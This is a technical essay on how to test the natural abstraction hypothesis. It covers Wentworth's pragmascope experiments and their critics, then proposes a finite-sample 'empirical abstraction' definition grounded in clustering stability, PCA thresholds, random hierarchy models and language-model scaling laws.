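Wentworth's 2021 plan included a type of experiment to test each of his three claims. All of them required calculating which information about one part of a simulated system is relevant far away. In general this problem is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest counting problems, for which nobody knows a fast method. Even writing down the answer can be impractical. In his example of a wooden chair, the state of one part consists of the states of many small patches. If there were 100 patches with 10 possible states each, a table listing every combination would need 10^100 entries.

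He had a working method for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes, and hoped to extend it by treating chaotic systems as approximately linear in small regions. This failed because chaos is not visible in a small region. If we repeatedly double a number between 0 and 1 on an unlimited number line, later readings give the starting value with ever greater precision. But if we keep only the part after the decimal point, each doubling erases one binary digit of the starting value, so after ten steps the first ten digits are gone. Within a small enough region, both processes double distances. They differ because the second wraps back to 0 whenever it reaches 1, which a local approximation leaves out.

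Wentworth returned to theory, and his results included the telephone theorem. The theorem offered a way to avoid the counting problem, because finding a conserved quantity only requires solving equations. After six months he felt very close to a program that could take a simulation and output its natural abstractions. In 2022 he called the proposed tool a "pragmascope", from the Greek word for a thing, and wrote that the core theory was about 80 per cent settled.

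He compared the pragmascope to a thermometer, which is useful because a single number for each object predicts which of two objects will warm up when they touch. A pragmascope would likewise depend on different learners using the same summaries. If it found no common concepts in two networks, it would be hard to tell whether the networks had none or the tool was bad, because there is no established instrument to check it against.

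One of Wentworth's proposed experiments used two networks with different architectures, both trained to zero error on the same data. In most directions, small changes to such a network's parameters barely affect its errors, but in a few "narrow" directions the errors rise quickly. He planned to find the small change in the training data that would move the first network along one of its narrow directions, then see how the same change affected the second network. He tried this on a simple classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A handful of images that the network got wrong or barely got right dominated the results, and the effect he was looking for mattered little.

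One objection to the design was that two networks with zero error behave almost identically on the data, so a match between them might reflect only their behaviour, not their internal concepts. Networks that still make errors would be a better test, because both being right would explain less of their agreement.

Wentworth had more success with networks that generate images from a short list of latent numbers. He took two trained networks, found latent numbers for which they produced nearly the same image, and calculated how small changes in those numbers would alter each image. The networks roughly agreed on how the image could vary. Non-adjacent parts of the image also depended mostly on the same few directions in latent space and were otherwise nearly independent, as a local version of the hypothesis predicts. He called this rough heuristic testing and said that he had not carefully derived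 the predictions from the theory. Two networks that had both learned the same collection of images well would probably agree in this way too, so the result is modest support for shared internal concepts.

In their 2023 critique, Chan, Lang and Jenner found it worrying that major experiments were still missing, almost two years after Wentworth announced the project and more than three years after he began work on natural abstractions. They thought interpretability researchers were already making progress on whether networks share concepts, but were unsure whether Wentworth's programme was much closer to a major test than when it started.

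Wentworth replied that he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, but that it was hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing while he was still working out the details. He ran experiments when they helped him find the right theory, and he thought academic incentives favoured results that were easy to defend over informative ones. He liked the critics' suggested experiments and said he had run similar simple checks on MNIST networks the previous summer, looking at information over a distance. One critic answered that more precision would itself help reach true and useful results quickly.

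The reply is reasonable for someone choosing what to work on next, since testing a half-finished theory may not reveal much. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to believe the hypothesis, because if testing is always put off until the theory is ready, the theory can never fail a test. *The Plan 2025 Update* still only proposes comparing several architectures on several datasets. Machine learning researchers outside the programme, such as Bangachev and colleagues, have compared many trained networks, but they used their own definitions of agreement.

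### Whether the claim is clear enough

Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher, has made the more basic objection that the hypothesis is too unclear, and that she wasn't sure what it would mean for it to be true or false. She was responding to the view that humanity would be in terrible trouble if natural abstraction failed. If the worry is that AI systems will behave catastrophically in unfamiliar situations, she would prefer to estimate the probability of that directly from how they have behaved so far.

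Her objection is strong against the claim that a wide range of learners eventually use roughly the same abstractions, because "wide range", "eventually" and "roughly" are undefined. It is weaker against narrower claims. For example, an experiment could disprove a prediction that two specific architectures, trained on a given number of images, will reach a given level of agreement. Estimating the risk directly requires deciding which systems and situations count as similar to those already observed, so it also needs a good way of grouping things.

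Another suggestion, from a reviewer of the 2023 critique, is to bring in learning theory. The reviewer argued that a claim about what all minds learn needs an account of the learning process, including which abstractions a learner can acquire from a reasonable amount of data and computation. The number of examples required, called the *sample complexity*, is central to the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in the 1980s. A PAC learner has to reach a chosen accuracy, with a chosen probability, after a number of examples that can be stated in advance. Shafer (2021), in the lecture notes *Language Identification in the Limit*, presents the limitations of Gold's older definition as part of the motivation for Valiant's.

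A commenter on the pragmascope proposal said it would help to have a theorem showing that learners can acquire models built from Wentworth's abstractions with few examples, and that this advantage disappears if any important part of his definition is removed. Wentworth thought this was entirely the wrong question. Something can be easy to learn without being what most learners converge to, and learners might converge on some of these models even if the whole class were hard to learn. He wanted to know whether a wide variety of minds find such abstractions useful, and he expected experiments with the pragmascope to settle this before anyone had a proof. The commenter then asked how one would decide this, even in principle, for a particular learner with a particular set of possible models.

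Wentworth is right that efficient learning does not imply convergence. But suppose a theorem showed that any learner in a defined class, in a world with defined properties, acquires a given abstraction within a million examples. If two learners thought to be in that class still disagreed about the abstraction after ten million examples, that would be evidence that the learners or the world did not meet the theorem's conditions.

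## Defining an abstraction from a finite training set

Without such a theorem, researchers can still ask which summaries a group of learners share after training on one particular dataset. The answer does not depend on what would happen with more data, so an experiment can settle it. Several papers have defined concepts, explanations or summaries relative to a finite set of observations, under various names. None of those names quite fits a summary that separately trained learners share, so we can use *empirical abstraction* as a convenient label. In developmental psychology, the same phrase refers to what a child learns from the observable properties of objects rather than from coordinating its own actions.

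### Concepts in a table of objects

Formal concept analysis, a method for finding patterns in data, starts with a table that lists which objects have which attributes. A *formal concept* is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, where no other object in the table has all of those attributes. For example, if the only flying egg-layers in a table are a sparrow, an owl and a moth, and all three are brown, then "brown" is part of the concept of flying egg-layers. Adding a green parrot to the table would remove "brown" from that concept.

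A concept's *stability* is the proportion of subsets of its objects that have exactly the same attributes in common as the full set. In an example from Buzmakov, Kuznetsov and Napoli's *Scalable Estimates of Concept Stability*, four objects share one attribute, and no two of them share anything else. Of the 16 subsets, the four single objects have extra attributes, and the empty set counts as having every attribute. The other 11 have only the shared attribute in common, so the stability is 11/16, or 0.69. With ten such objects it would be 0.99. In experiments, Buzmakov and colleagues found that concepts with high stability in one sample tend to have high stability in other samples from the same population.

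This definition doesn't require a limit or a probability distribution, but it works only when someone has already listed the attributes. A trained network has no such list, so we have to look for concepts in what several networks have in common.

### Building the definition

An empirical abstraction depends on six choices, which researchers should make before looking at the results:

1. *The data.* For example, 500 recorded runs of gearboxes.
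2. *The family of learners.* This might be two architectures with ten random seeds each. The choice includes the size of the starting weights and when training stops, because both can change the result. In the small network that Yang and colleagues solved, alignment never rises above its final value if the starting weights are very large, whereas very small ones produce the long, misleading plateau.
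3. *The test inputs.* For example, 200 further runs that no network trained on.
4. *The equivalence.* This specifies which differences between two representations count as no difference, such as exchanging two neurons or changing the units of a quantity.
5. *The queries.* These are the predictions that the summary has to support, such as how far the output shaft will turn in the next second, and how accurate they have to be.
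6. *The threshold.* For example, 90 per cent of the learners.

An empirical abstraction is then a summary that answers the queries accurately enough on the test inputs and appears, up to the chosen equivalence, in at least the threshold share of the learners. If researchers find speed in 19 of the 20 networks but temperature in only seven, speed is an empirical abstraction of these data for this family and temperature is not.

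The queries rule out trivial cases. A summary that equals 7 for every input recurs in every network, but it predicts nothing.

A definition that uses linear equivalence cannot distinguish a quantity from a blend of quantities. Testing claim 1b, that the abstractions form a discrete set, therefore requires a stricter equivalence that allows changes of order and scale but no mixing. The result can also depend on which score researchers use to compare representations.

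The result applies only to inputs like the test inputs. Similarly, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines an explanation as faithful to a network over a data distribution if it closely reproduces the network's activity, layer by layer, on inputs from that distribution. An explanation can be faithful on gearbox runs at room temperature but not on runs in the cold.

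### Stability at a given sample size

So far the definition concerns a single training set. To see how much a result depends on the particular examples, we can compare learners that trained on different samples of the same size. Statisticians already do this for clustering, the task of sorting unlabelled data into groups. von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defines the instability of a clustering algorithm as the expected distance between the groupings it produces from two samples of n examples. If we replace the groupings with representations, we get a precise version of the disagreement D(n):

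D(n) = E[d(R_S, R_S′)].

S and S′ are two random samples of n examples, and R_S and R_S′ are the representations that learners from the family acquire from them. The distance d between these representations is measured on the test inputs after the best allowed relabelling, on a scale from 0 to 1. E is the average over samples and learners. The stability at sample size n is 1 − D(n).

Researchers who have only one dataset can draw smaller samples from it, but they have to choose how much the samples overlap. Two random samples that each contain 90 per cent of a dataset share about 90 per cent of their examples, so agreement between them is hardly surprising. Two separate halves share no examples, but each may be too small to show the structure. Von Luxburg describes this trade-off as hard to quantify. The instability scores also need a baseline, because instability tends to rise with the number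 of clusters even in data with no clusters. One way to get a baseline is to shuffle each column of the data separately, which destroys the relationships between columns, and then measure instability again. Similarly, if networks trained on shuffled gearbox records agree as much as those trained on the real records, the agreement does not come from how gearboxes work.

The claim that speed is an empirical abstraction can now support three predictions, each of which could fail:

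1. *New seeds.* If researchers train another 20 networks from the same family on the same 500 runs, speed should again appear in about 90 per cent of them or more. If the true rate is 90 per cent, a count of 15 or fewer has only about a 4 per cent chance, so that result would count against the claim.
2. *A fresh sample.* If the same factory records another 500 runs, networks trained on the new runs should disagree with the original ones by no more than a stated amount, such as 0.1.
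3. *A larger sample.* With 2,000 runs in each sample instead of 500, the disagreement should be about half as large, because sampling error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

The first prediction follows almost directly from the definition. The second and third go beyond it, so someone could accept that speed is an empirical abstraction of the original 500 runs and still doubt them.

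### Earlier definitions tied to data

*Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) defines an abstraction as a small set of summaries that can answer a set of queries about a system. To test the summaries, we find the probability distribution with the greatest entropy among those consistent with them, which assumes as little as possible beyond what they contain. We then compare the answers from this distribution with the answers from the real system. The difference, usually measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the abstraction's *leakiness*.

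For example, suppose a gearbox can run at 1, 2 or 3 turns per second. In the data, half the runs were at 1 and half at 3, and the summary keeps only the average, which is 2. The most non-committal distribution with that average gives each speed a probability of one third. If the query is the average speed, the summary does not leak. If the query is whether a run was at exactly 2 turns per second, the answer is always no, but the distribution gives "yes" a probability of one third. The leakiness is then about 0.58 bits.

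Millidge proposes learning abstractions by minimising leakiness, which can be calculated from a finite dataset. When the only query is to reproduce the data in full, this reduces to maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. If seven of ten gearbox runs were clockwise, the summary would then be 70 per cent clockwise, whatever the true proportion is.

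Millidge's definition supplies the queries that an empirical abstraction needs, but it does not require different learners to agree. Leakiness also does not help in choosing between a quantity and its blends. Two averages contain the same information as their sum and difference, so both pairs lead to the same guess and leak by the same amount. Only comparing learners could show that one pair is more common.

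*Theory of Machine Learning with Limited Data* (Sapir, 2022) breaks more radically with the limit. Standard statistical theory assumes that a fixed probability distribution generates the data and that the training set can grow indefinitely. Sapir objects that someone applying machine learning has one finite sample and an urgent decision to make, and proposes to treat learning as a search for the best explanation of that sample. The philosopher Charles Peirce called this kind of inference *abduction*. A good explanation should give similar outputs for similar inputs, and those outputs should also be close to the ones observed for similar inputs. Sapir formalises this as a rule that pairs instances, measures how far apart their outputs are and combines the differences into a single score. All fourteen popular textbook learners that Sapir tested follow a rule of this form.

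But learners can follow rules of this form and still disagree. Suppose runs at 1, 2 and 3 turns per second warmed a gearbox by 2, 4 and 7 degrees. A learner that fits the straight line with the smallest average absolute error picks 2.5x − 0.5, where x is the speed. One that minimises the average squared error picks 2.5x − 0.67. Sapir's theory permits both, so it explains why each line is a reasonable account of the sample, but not which features of the two would recur in other learners. Sapir also quotes the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, who defends the limit of unlimited data by arguing that developing any theory requires some concepts.

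Höltgen and Williamson (2024) share some of these doubts in *Five reasons against assuming a data-generating distribution in Machine Learning*. They argue that true data-generating distributions do not exist and that assuming one can hide researchers' choices. They suggest working with finite populations instead, such as all the gearbox runs in one factory this year. D(n) still makes sense on this view, because its probabilities come from the researchers' random choice of runs and they need not assume any others.

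In learning theory, *algorithmic stability* measures how much a learner's errors change when its training set changes slightly, for instance by losing one example. If the change in errors is always small, the error on the training set is a good guide to the error on new examples from the same source. This helps predict accuracy, but two networks with exactly the same errors can have different representations. In *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál pointed out that any function with a low error is acceptable in classification, whereas in clustering it matters which of several equally good solutions the algorithm returns. Looking for abstractions is more like clustering in this respect.

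### A warning from clustering

Clustering usually has no correct labels to check against. In *Towards a Statistical Theory of Clustering*, von Luxburg and Ben-David therefore proposed stability and proofs of convergence as the main replacements for the guarantees about new data that classification offers. Researchers often choose the number of clusters in a dataset by trying several and keeping the one that gives the most stable results. Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2006 that this method can fail badly with large samples.

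Their small example uses *k-means*, a method that places k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Suppose the data lie on a line, with half the points spread evenly between 0 and 4 and the other half between 12 and 16. The data form two clusters, but we ask for three, so the algorithm has to split one of them. Centres at 1, 3 and 14 are exactly as good as centres at 2, 13 and 15, so which cluster it splits depends on small random differences in the sample. This instability correctly suggests that three is the wrong number of clusters.

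If 1 per cent of the points are moved from the left cluster to the right, cutting the right cluster gives an average squared distance of 0.823 and cutting the left gives 0.843, so cutting the right is the single best answer. The table shows roughly how often two samples would lead to cuts in different clusters.

| Points in each sample | Clusters of 50% and 50% | Clusters of 49% and 51% |
|---|---|---|
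| 100 | 50% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 50% | Almost never |

With 100,000 points, the three-cluster answer is almost perfectly stable but just as wrong as before. A more extreme example is a set of points spread evenly along a single interval. The points form no clusters, but k-means divides the interval into k equal pieces, and with enough data the result is stable for every k.

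If one solution is better by some margin than every substantially different solution, a large enough sample will measure their quality accurately enough to reveal this, and nearly every sample will lead to almost the same answer. If the population is symmetric and its best solutions are mirror images of each other, a sample and its mirror image are equally likely and give mirrored answers, so the answers will keep differing between samples, however large the samples are. With unlimited data, stability therefore mainly shows whether the objective has a unique optimum. Real data are rarely perfectly symmetric, so a unique optimum is common whether or not the clusters are real.

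The same could happen with networks. If a training objective has one best representation, up to relabelling, learners that always find it will agree completely in the limit, even if that representation cuts a natural category in half. Measurements at a finite n can be more revealing. In the table, for example, the arbitrary cut is clearly unstable at 1,000 points.

*Clustering Stability* (2010) gives reasons to think the warning is too pessimistic about real algorithms. The theorem assumes an ideal algorithm that always finds the best solution, but real k-means starts from randomly placed centres, improves them step by step and often stops at a worse solution. Suppose there are two well-separated groups and three centres, with at least one starting in each group. Then about half of all runs split the first group and half split the second, even with unlimited data. With two centres, one starting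 in each group, every run finds the two groups. Random starts thus cause *jumping* between solutions, while new samples mostly cause *jitter*, which is slight movement in the boundaries of one solution.

The third prediction about speed helps to separate these effects. Jitter shrinks with the square root of the sample size, at least for k-means with a single best solution, so quadrupling the sample should halve it. Jumping caused by random starts may not shrink at all. The amount of jitter also helps show where a boundary lies, because a boundary through a crowded region moves across more points than one through a gap. In the example, the boundary between two clusters falls in the empty stretch between 4 and 12, where it can move without changing which cluster any point belongs to.

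Training a network also starts randomly and improves gradually, so comparing seeds may reveal more than the theorem suggests. But the proofs about real k-means cover only very simple cases, and von Luxburg expects the approach to work for around ten clusters rather than a hundred. It is also unreliable when there are too few centres. With three equal groups and two centres, k-means nearly always merged the same pair, but when one group was three times as large as each of the others, the merged pair varied.

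### Hard cases

Suppose every gearbox in the training data has a lamp that lights up when the gear turns clockwise. The networks may all learn to detect the lamp instead of the motion. The lamp would then recur across seeds, and more data from the same factory would not help, because it would contain the lamp too. Under the definition, the lamp is an empirical abstraction. That correctly describes what these networks learned from these data, but it would be misleading to read it as a discovery about gears. To find out what the networks rely on, researchers need test runs with the lamp disconnected, because in ordinary runs the lamp always matches the gear's direction.

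A concept missing from the training set, like snow for the islander, usually fails the test, so "not an empirical abstraction of these photographs" is a much weaker claim than "not a natural abstraction". The result also depends on the test inputs. Networks that have never seen snow might still represent snowy photographs similarly because the photographs are all unusually bright. If the test inputs include no other bright scenes, the networks will appear to have a concept of snow.

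Memorised quirks are more dangerous because they can pass the test across seeds. If one photograph of a dog has the label "cat", every network large enough to fit all its training labels will classify that photograph as a cat. The networks agree only because they were all trained on the same mistake. Testing on new photographs removes much of the problem. Training networks on separate halves of the data also exposes the mistake, because only one half contains the photograph. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that, in the extreme case, networks trained on randomised data may memorise it without learning to generalise.

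The stability score for formal concepts detects the same weakness. *On interestingness measures of formal concepts* (2016) describes stability as a measure of *overfitting*, which means adapting too closely to particular examples. In the table of flying egg-layers, only the parrot keeps "brown" out of the concept. Half of all subsets leave the parrot out, so the concept's stability cannot exceed 0.5. This safeguard fails if the quirk appears many times. If there were a thousand copies of the mislabelled photograph, both halves would almost certainly contain some of them, and the mistake would then behave like the lamp.

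### Claims about new data and future systems

The main objection to the definition is that it loses what made the natural abstraction hypothesis interesting. The hypothesis was meant to support predictions about learners that nobody has built yet, in situations that no training set includes. The finding that 19 out of 20 networks represented speed after training on 500 particular runs does not support such predictions by itself.

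Defenders can reply that they can still make claims about new data, as long as they state and test those claims separately. Other work on learned representations already makes this separation. *Learning Internal Representations* (2019), a doctoral thesis about learning one representation for many related tasks, defines a representation's empirical error on the training sample separately from its true error. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers an agent that learns from n experiences which situations to treat alike. It proves that, if new situations come from the same distribution as the old ones, the loss from using this grouping in them stays within a bound with high probability. The bound depends on the training error, the flexibility of the set of groupings and n.

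That requirement is strong. Even when the distribution stays the same, stability in a finite sample can differ from the "true" stability, and Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) found that no guarantee can limit the difference without strong assumptions about the distribution. Researchers who want to make a claim about a larger sample therefore have to state a prediction and then collect the sample.

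The reply works well for new data from the same source, because anyone can draw a fresh sample, but it is weaker for future systems. A new architecture is not a random draw from the family researchers have already tested, so the success of 20 old networks gives no statistical guarantee about it. Researchers can still predict, before anyone trains the new system, that at least 90 per cent of its seeds will represent speed. If the prediction fails, the finding does not extend to the new architecture. But to have much confidence in the prediction, they need some reason to expect new learners to resemble old ones, and the natural abstraction hypothesis was supposed to provide that reason.

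## How much data a learner needs before it forms an abstraction

A prediction about a larger sample is more credible if it comes from a theory of how learning depends on the amount of data. Researchers have such theories for a few simplified problems, and the theories do not always predict steady improvement. A learner can learn almost nothing from its data until the training set reaches a certain size, even when every copy of that learner would arrive at the same summary with unlimited data.

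### One hidden direction

For example, a gearbox might have 1,000 sensors, each with independent noise of variance 1. The gearbox's temperature varies from run to run and shifts the readings in a fixed pattern, such as raising sensor 1 twice as much as sensor 2 and lowering sensor 3. The readings from one run are a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and the temperature pattern is a direction in that space. If temperature adds an excess variance s of 0.5 along this direction, the readings have a variance of 1.5 along it and 1 along every direction at right angles to it.

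*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the direction along which the training examples vary most. With unlimited runs, it finds the temperature pattern exactly, so the pattern is PCA's limit abstraction. With fewer runs, the examples will vary a lot along some directions by chance, because a 1,000-dimensional space has so many of them. In 2,000 runs of pure noise, the largest variance along any direction is about 2.9, nearly twice the true variance of the pattern.

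The outcome depends on s and on g = p/n, the number of measurements divided by the number of examples. We can score an estimate by its *squared overlap* with the true direction, the square of the cosine of the angle between them. When g is below s²,

squared overlap = (1 − g/s²)/(1 + g/s),

and otherwise it is zero. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, proves this for the limit in which p and n grow together in a fixed ratio. His version also includes the noise level, and reduces to this one when the noise variance is 1. A recent book, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026), gives the same formula. Statisticians call the sudden change at g = s² the BBP phase transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains.

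For the gearbox, the threshold is 1,000/0.5², or 4,000 runs. The table shows the formulas' results for two PCA learners with separate samples.

| Runs per learner | Highest variance that noise alone produces | Highest variance in the data | Squared overlap with the true pattern | Angle between the two learners' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2.91 | 2.91 | 0 | about 90° |
| 4,000 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 | about 90° |
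| 8,000 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 0.40 | 66° |
| 16,000 | 1.56 | 1.69 | 0.67 | 48° |
| 100,000 | 1.21 | 1.53 | 0.94 | 20° |

The last column follows from the one before it. Each estimate combines the true pattern with an error in a random direction, and two random directions in a space this large are almost at right angles. The two estimates therefore share only the true pattern, and the cosine of the angle between them equals the squared overlap of each with that pattern. At 16,000 runs, each learner's estimate is about 35° from the true pattern and 48° from the other learner's estimate.

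With 2,000 runs each, the learners agree on essentially nothing. Each still produces a definite answer, but that answer reflects chance patterns in its own sample. The problem is visible only when the learners have separate samples, because two PCA learners given the same 2,000 runs would agree perfectly on a direction almost unrelated to temperature.

The formula describes very large systems, and with 1,000 sensors the change is less abrupt. *Estimating the principal components of correlation matrices from all their empirical eigenvectors* (2015) reports that below the threshold, the overlap shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions. At 2,000 runs, this leaves a squared overlap of perhaps 0.02. The overlap can also drop temporarily as a single sample grows. In a simulation with 600 measurements and a much stronger signal (s = 4), Nadler added examples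 gradually, and the overlap rose, fell sharply at 77 examples and then recovered. It fell because a direction due to noise had briefly become as variable as the true one. He warns that the same thing can happen when researchers redraw smaller samples from one dataset.

### The threshold depends on the learner

The 2,000 runs contain clear evidence of the temperature pattern. Someone who already knew the pattern could measure the variance along it and would get about 1.5, compared with 1 ± about 0.03 by chance. PCA misses it because it has to search every direction.

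A learner with a suitable bias needs less data because it has fewer possibilities to search. If temperature affected only one sensor, a learner that compared the sensors one at a time would easily find it in 2,000 runs, since the noisiest of the other 999 would have a variance of only about 1.1. PCA would still need more than 4,000 runs because it treats all directions alike. Nadler notes that methods like PCA may not be the best choice when researchers know in advance that a pattern is sparse or smooth. Wentworth's argument from child language relies on the same effect, with a much stronger bias.

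Each pattern also has its own threshold. With 1,000 sensors, the thresholds for patterns with excess variances of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 are 4,000, 100,000 and 2.5 million runs, respectively. Two learners with 50,000 runs each would therefore agree fairly well on the strongest pattern but hardly at all on the other two.

### Layers of synonyms

PCA finds a single direction, but everyday concepts seem to be built from simpler ones. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies this with an artificial task called the *random hierarchy model*. The model uses several levels of rules to expand class labels into strings of symbols, roughly as a picture of an animal contains a face and a body, and the face contains eyes and a mouth.

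In a version with eight classes, three levels and eight symbols on each level, the model replaces the class with a pair of symbols, replaces each of those with a pair from the level below, and does this once more to produce a string of eight symbols. For each replacement, it chooses at random among eight equivalent pairs, or *synonyms*. The rules are drawn at random and then fixed, and no pair has two meanings, so the 64 possible pairs on each level fall into eight groups of eight. Generating a string takes seven choices (1 + 2 + 4), so each class has 8⁷ strings, or about 2.1 million, for a total of about 16.8 million. A network receives only the strings and their classes, not the rules or intermediate symbols.

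A network that learned which bottom-level pairs are synonyms could replace each pair with one symbol, shortening the string from eight symbols to four, and repeat this until it reached the class. Each group of synonyms is an abstraction because it leaves out which synonym appeared and keeps what matters for the class.

Cagnetta and colleagues predict that a deep network needs about n_c × m^L examples to do this, where n_c is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms per symbol and L the number of levels. Here that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or about one string in 4,000. The argument compares a signal with sampling noise:

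1. Look at the first two symbols of each string. Synonymous pairs occur equally often with any given class, because they stand for the same higher-level symbol. Pairs that are not synonyms usually occur with it at different rates.
2. If a pair revealed nothing about the class, each class would have a probability of 1/8 given that pair. Under the random rules, the probability typically differs from this by about 35 per cent of its value. This difference is the signal.
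3. A network has to estimate these probabilities from its training set. Of P training strings, about P/512 have a given class and a given pair in first place. If that count is k, the estimate is typically off by a fraction of about 1/√k.
4. With 4,096 strings the count is 8, and the error is also about 35 per cent. With 400 strings the count is below one and the estimates are useless. With 40,000 it is 78 and the error is 11 per cent.

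Cagnetta and colleagues trained deep convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to successive patches of the input, on tasks with various numbers of classes, synonyms and levels. The size of the smallest training set that brought the error below a tenth of that from guessing closely followed the predicted n_c × m^L. They also swapped synonyms in the input and measured how much the network's internal activity changed, compared with the difference between two unrelated inputs. This sensitivity dropped at the predicted sample size. In the eight-class version, it dropped at about the same size for synonyms on all three levels, and the test error fell with it.

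Two networks trained on separate samples well above the threshold size should sort the pairs into the same groups of equivalent inputs, because the groups come from the rules. The networks could still encode those groups with different numbers.

In 2023, experiments and an approximate calculation supported the formula. Ren, Dandi and colleagues have since proved, in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), that about m^L examples are enough, apart from smaller factors, for a deep convolutional network trained one layer at a time. Their proof assumes that the designer knows how many symbols each rule produces, that no possible patch is too rare, and that patches with different meanings differ enough in the classes they predict. It doesn't show that networks must fail with fewer examples, and it doesn't cover training all the layers together,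 which is how most real networks are trained.

Ren and colleagues also point out that a network generally cannot recover the original rules exactly without seeing the intermediate symbols. In their construction, the network instead represents each patch by the probability of each class given that patch. This is enough to tell the groups apart, and other learners could also arrive at this representation.

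### Learners with other thresholds

Other learners need very different amounts of data for the same task. Cagnetta and colleagues found that two-layer networks had to see a substantial fraction of all possible strings, which would mean millions instead of thousands in the version with eight classes. Deep networks had a similar problem when trained in a "lazy" way that hardly changes their internal features. A clustering method could in theory find the bottom-level synonyms with about √n_c × m^L examples, or about 1,450.

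They also altered the rules so that no single patch gave any information about the class. The groups of synonyms still existed, and knowing them would still have solved the task. But deep networks did little better than guessing even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible strings, particularly when there were more than two symbols per level. A standard learner can therefore fail to find a useful abstraction that is present in the data, even when it trains on almost every possible example.

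The amount of data needed also depends on the training objective. In *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of rules to train diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. The models learned the levels in order from the bottom, and needed about m^(ℓ+1) examples to satisfy the rules up to level ℓ. With eight synonyms (m = 8), that is roughly 64, 512 and 4,096 examples for the three levels, ignoring constant factors. A diffusion model trained on 1,000 strings should therefore mostly get the lower two levels right and the top one wrong, while a classifier trained on the same strings would hardly have begun to group synonyms. With 100,000 strings, both should have learned all three levels.

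Favero and colleagues saw a similar progression in models trained on web text and on photographs. The models' output became coherent over longer stretches as the training set or the training time grew. This supports the order of learning but does not test the formula, because nobody knows how many synonyms or levels a photograph has.

### How far back a language model can look

Under the *scaling laws* of language models, the avoidable part of the error falls as a power of the number of training tokens. In a more recent theory, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) derive the exponent from two properties that researchers can measure in real text (*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*).

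1. Tokens that are further apart are less strongly correlated. At a distance of n tokens, the strength of the correlation falls roughly as n^(−β).
2. A training set of P tokens gives these correlations with a sampling error of about 1/√P.
3. A model can learn to use a token n places back only when the correlation is larger than the error. The longest usable context therefore grows in proportion to P^(1/(2β)).
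4. Each extension of the context makes the next token a little easier to predict. The uncertainty that more context could still remove falls as n^(−γ).
5. If the model quickly learns to make good use of the context available to it, its avoidable error falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

They tested this on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

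| | TinyStories | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| β, how fast correlations weaken | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, how fast extra context stops helping | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Usable context with ten times the data | 3.7 times as long | 3.4 times as long |
| Avoidable error with ten times the data | 35% lower | 28% lower |

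The researchers then trained models from scratch on different amounts of text. The learning curves for different context lengths nearly coincided after being rescaled as the theory requires. On WikiText, the measured exponent was compatible with the prediction even when they fitted all eight points of the learning curve. On TinyStories, it was compatible when they fitted up to the first ten of twelve points.

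This is impressive for a theory with no adjustable parameters, although γ is not measured purely from the text. Counting every long sequence of tokens is impractical, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the errors of the models trained on the most data. This means one of the theory's two inputs comes from the kind of model the theory describes. They found that several architectures give nearly the same γ, which makes this less of a concern.

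The fit is also imperfect. WikiText correlations follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and a different one beyond that, but the prediction uses only the first. For one architecture on TinyStories, the curves lined up better with a β of 0.6 to 0.7, which is below the measured range.

The theory connects the amount of data with the distance that information travels. The telephone theorem describes the limit as this distance goes to infinity. Using information from ten times further back in TinyStories takes about 57 times as much text. With any fixed training set, a model of this kind can't learn to use information beyond some distance, though the text there may still be relevant. Two language models with very different amounts of training data could differ over a concept that depends on distant parts of a story because only one can connect those parts. Even if both can, the theory does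 not show that they will summarise the story the same way.

### Predictions at stated sample sizes

These models give the rate at which learners converge as data grows, which a claim about the limit does not. If the gearbox data have the assumed form, two PCA learners should be about 48° apart with 16,000 runs each and about 25° apart with 64,000 each. An angle of 80° at 16,000 runs would show that the account was wrong. Too little data could not explain that result, because the threshold was 4,000 runs.

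The reply is unavailable only if someone fixed the value of s beforehand, which is hard to do. In the first two rows of the table, the highest variance in the data is the same as noise alone would produce, so a researcher with 2,000 runs who looks only at that number cannot tell a pattern that is too weak to find from one that does not exist. The language theory's parameter, β, is easier to fix beforehand because anyone can estimate it by counting pairs of tokens before training a model.

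The rule of thumb that four times the data halves the disagreement between learners depends on the amount of data and how disagreement is measured. The angle roughly halves between 16,000 and 64,000 runs, but between 2,000 and 8,000 runs it falls only from about 90° to 66°. One minus the cosine of the angle falls from 0.33 to 0.09 between 16,000 and 64,000 runs, which is closer to a factor of four.

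Extrapolation is least safe across a threshold. Measurements at 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 runs would show two learners nearly at right angles, with no visible trend. A researcher could conclude from them that the learners will never agree. A researcher who started at 16,000 runs would see steady convergence on the strongest pattern, but could not infer when the learners would begin to agree on a weaker one.

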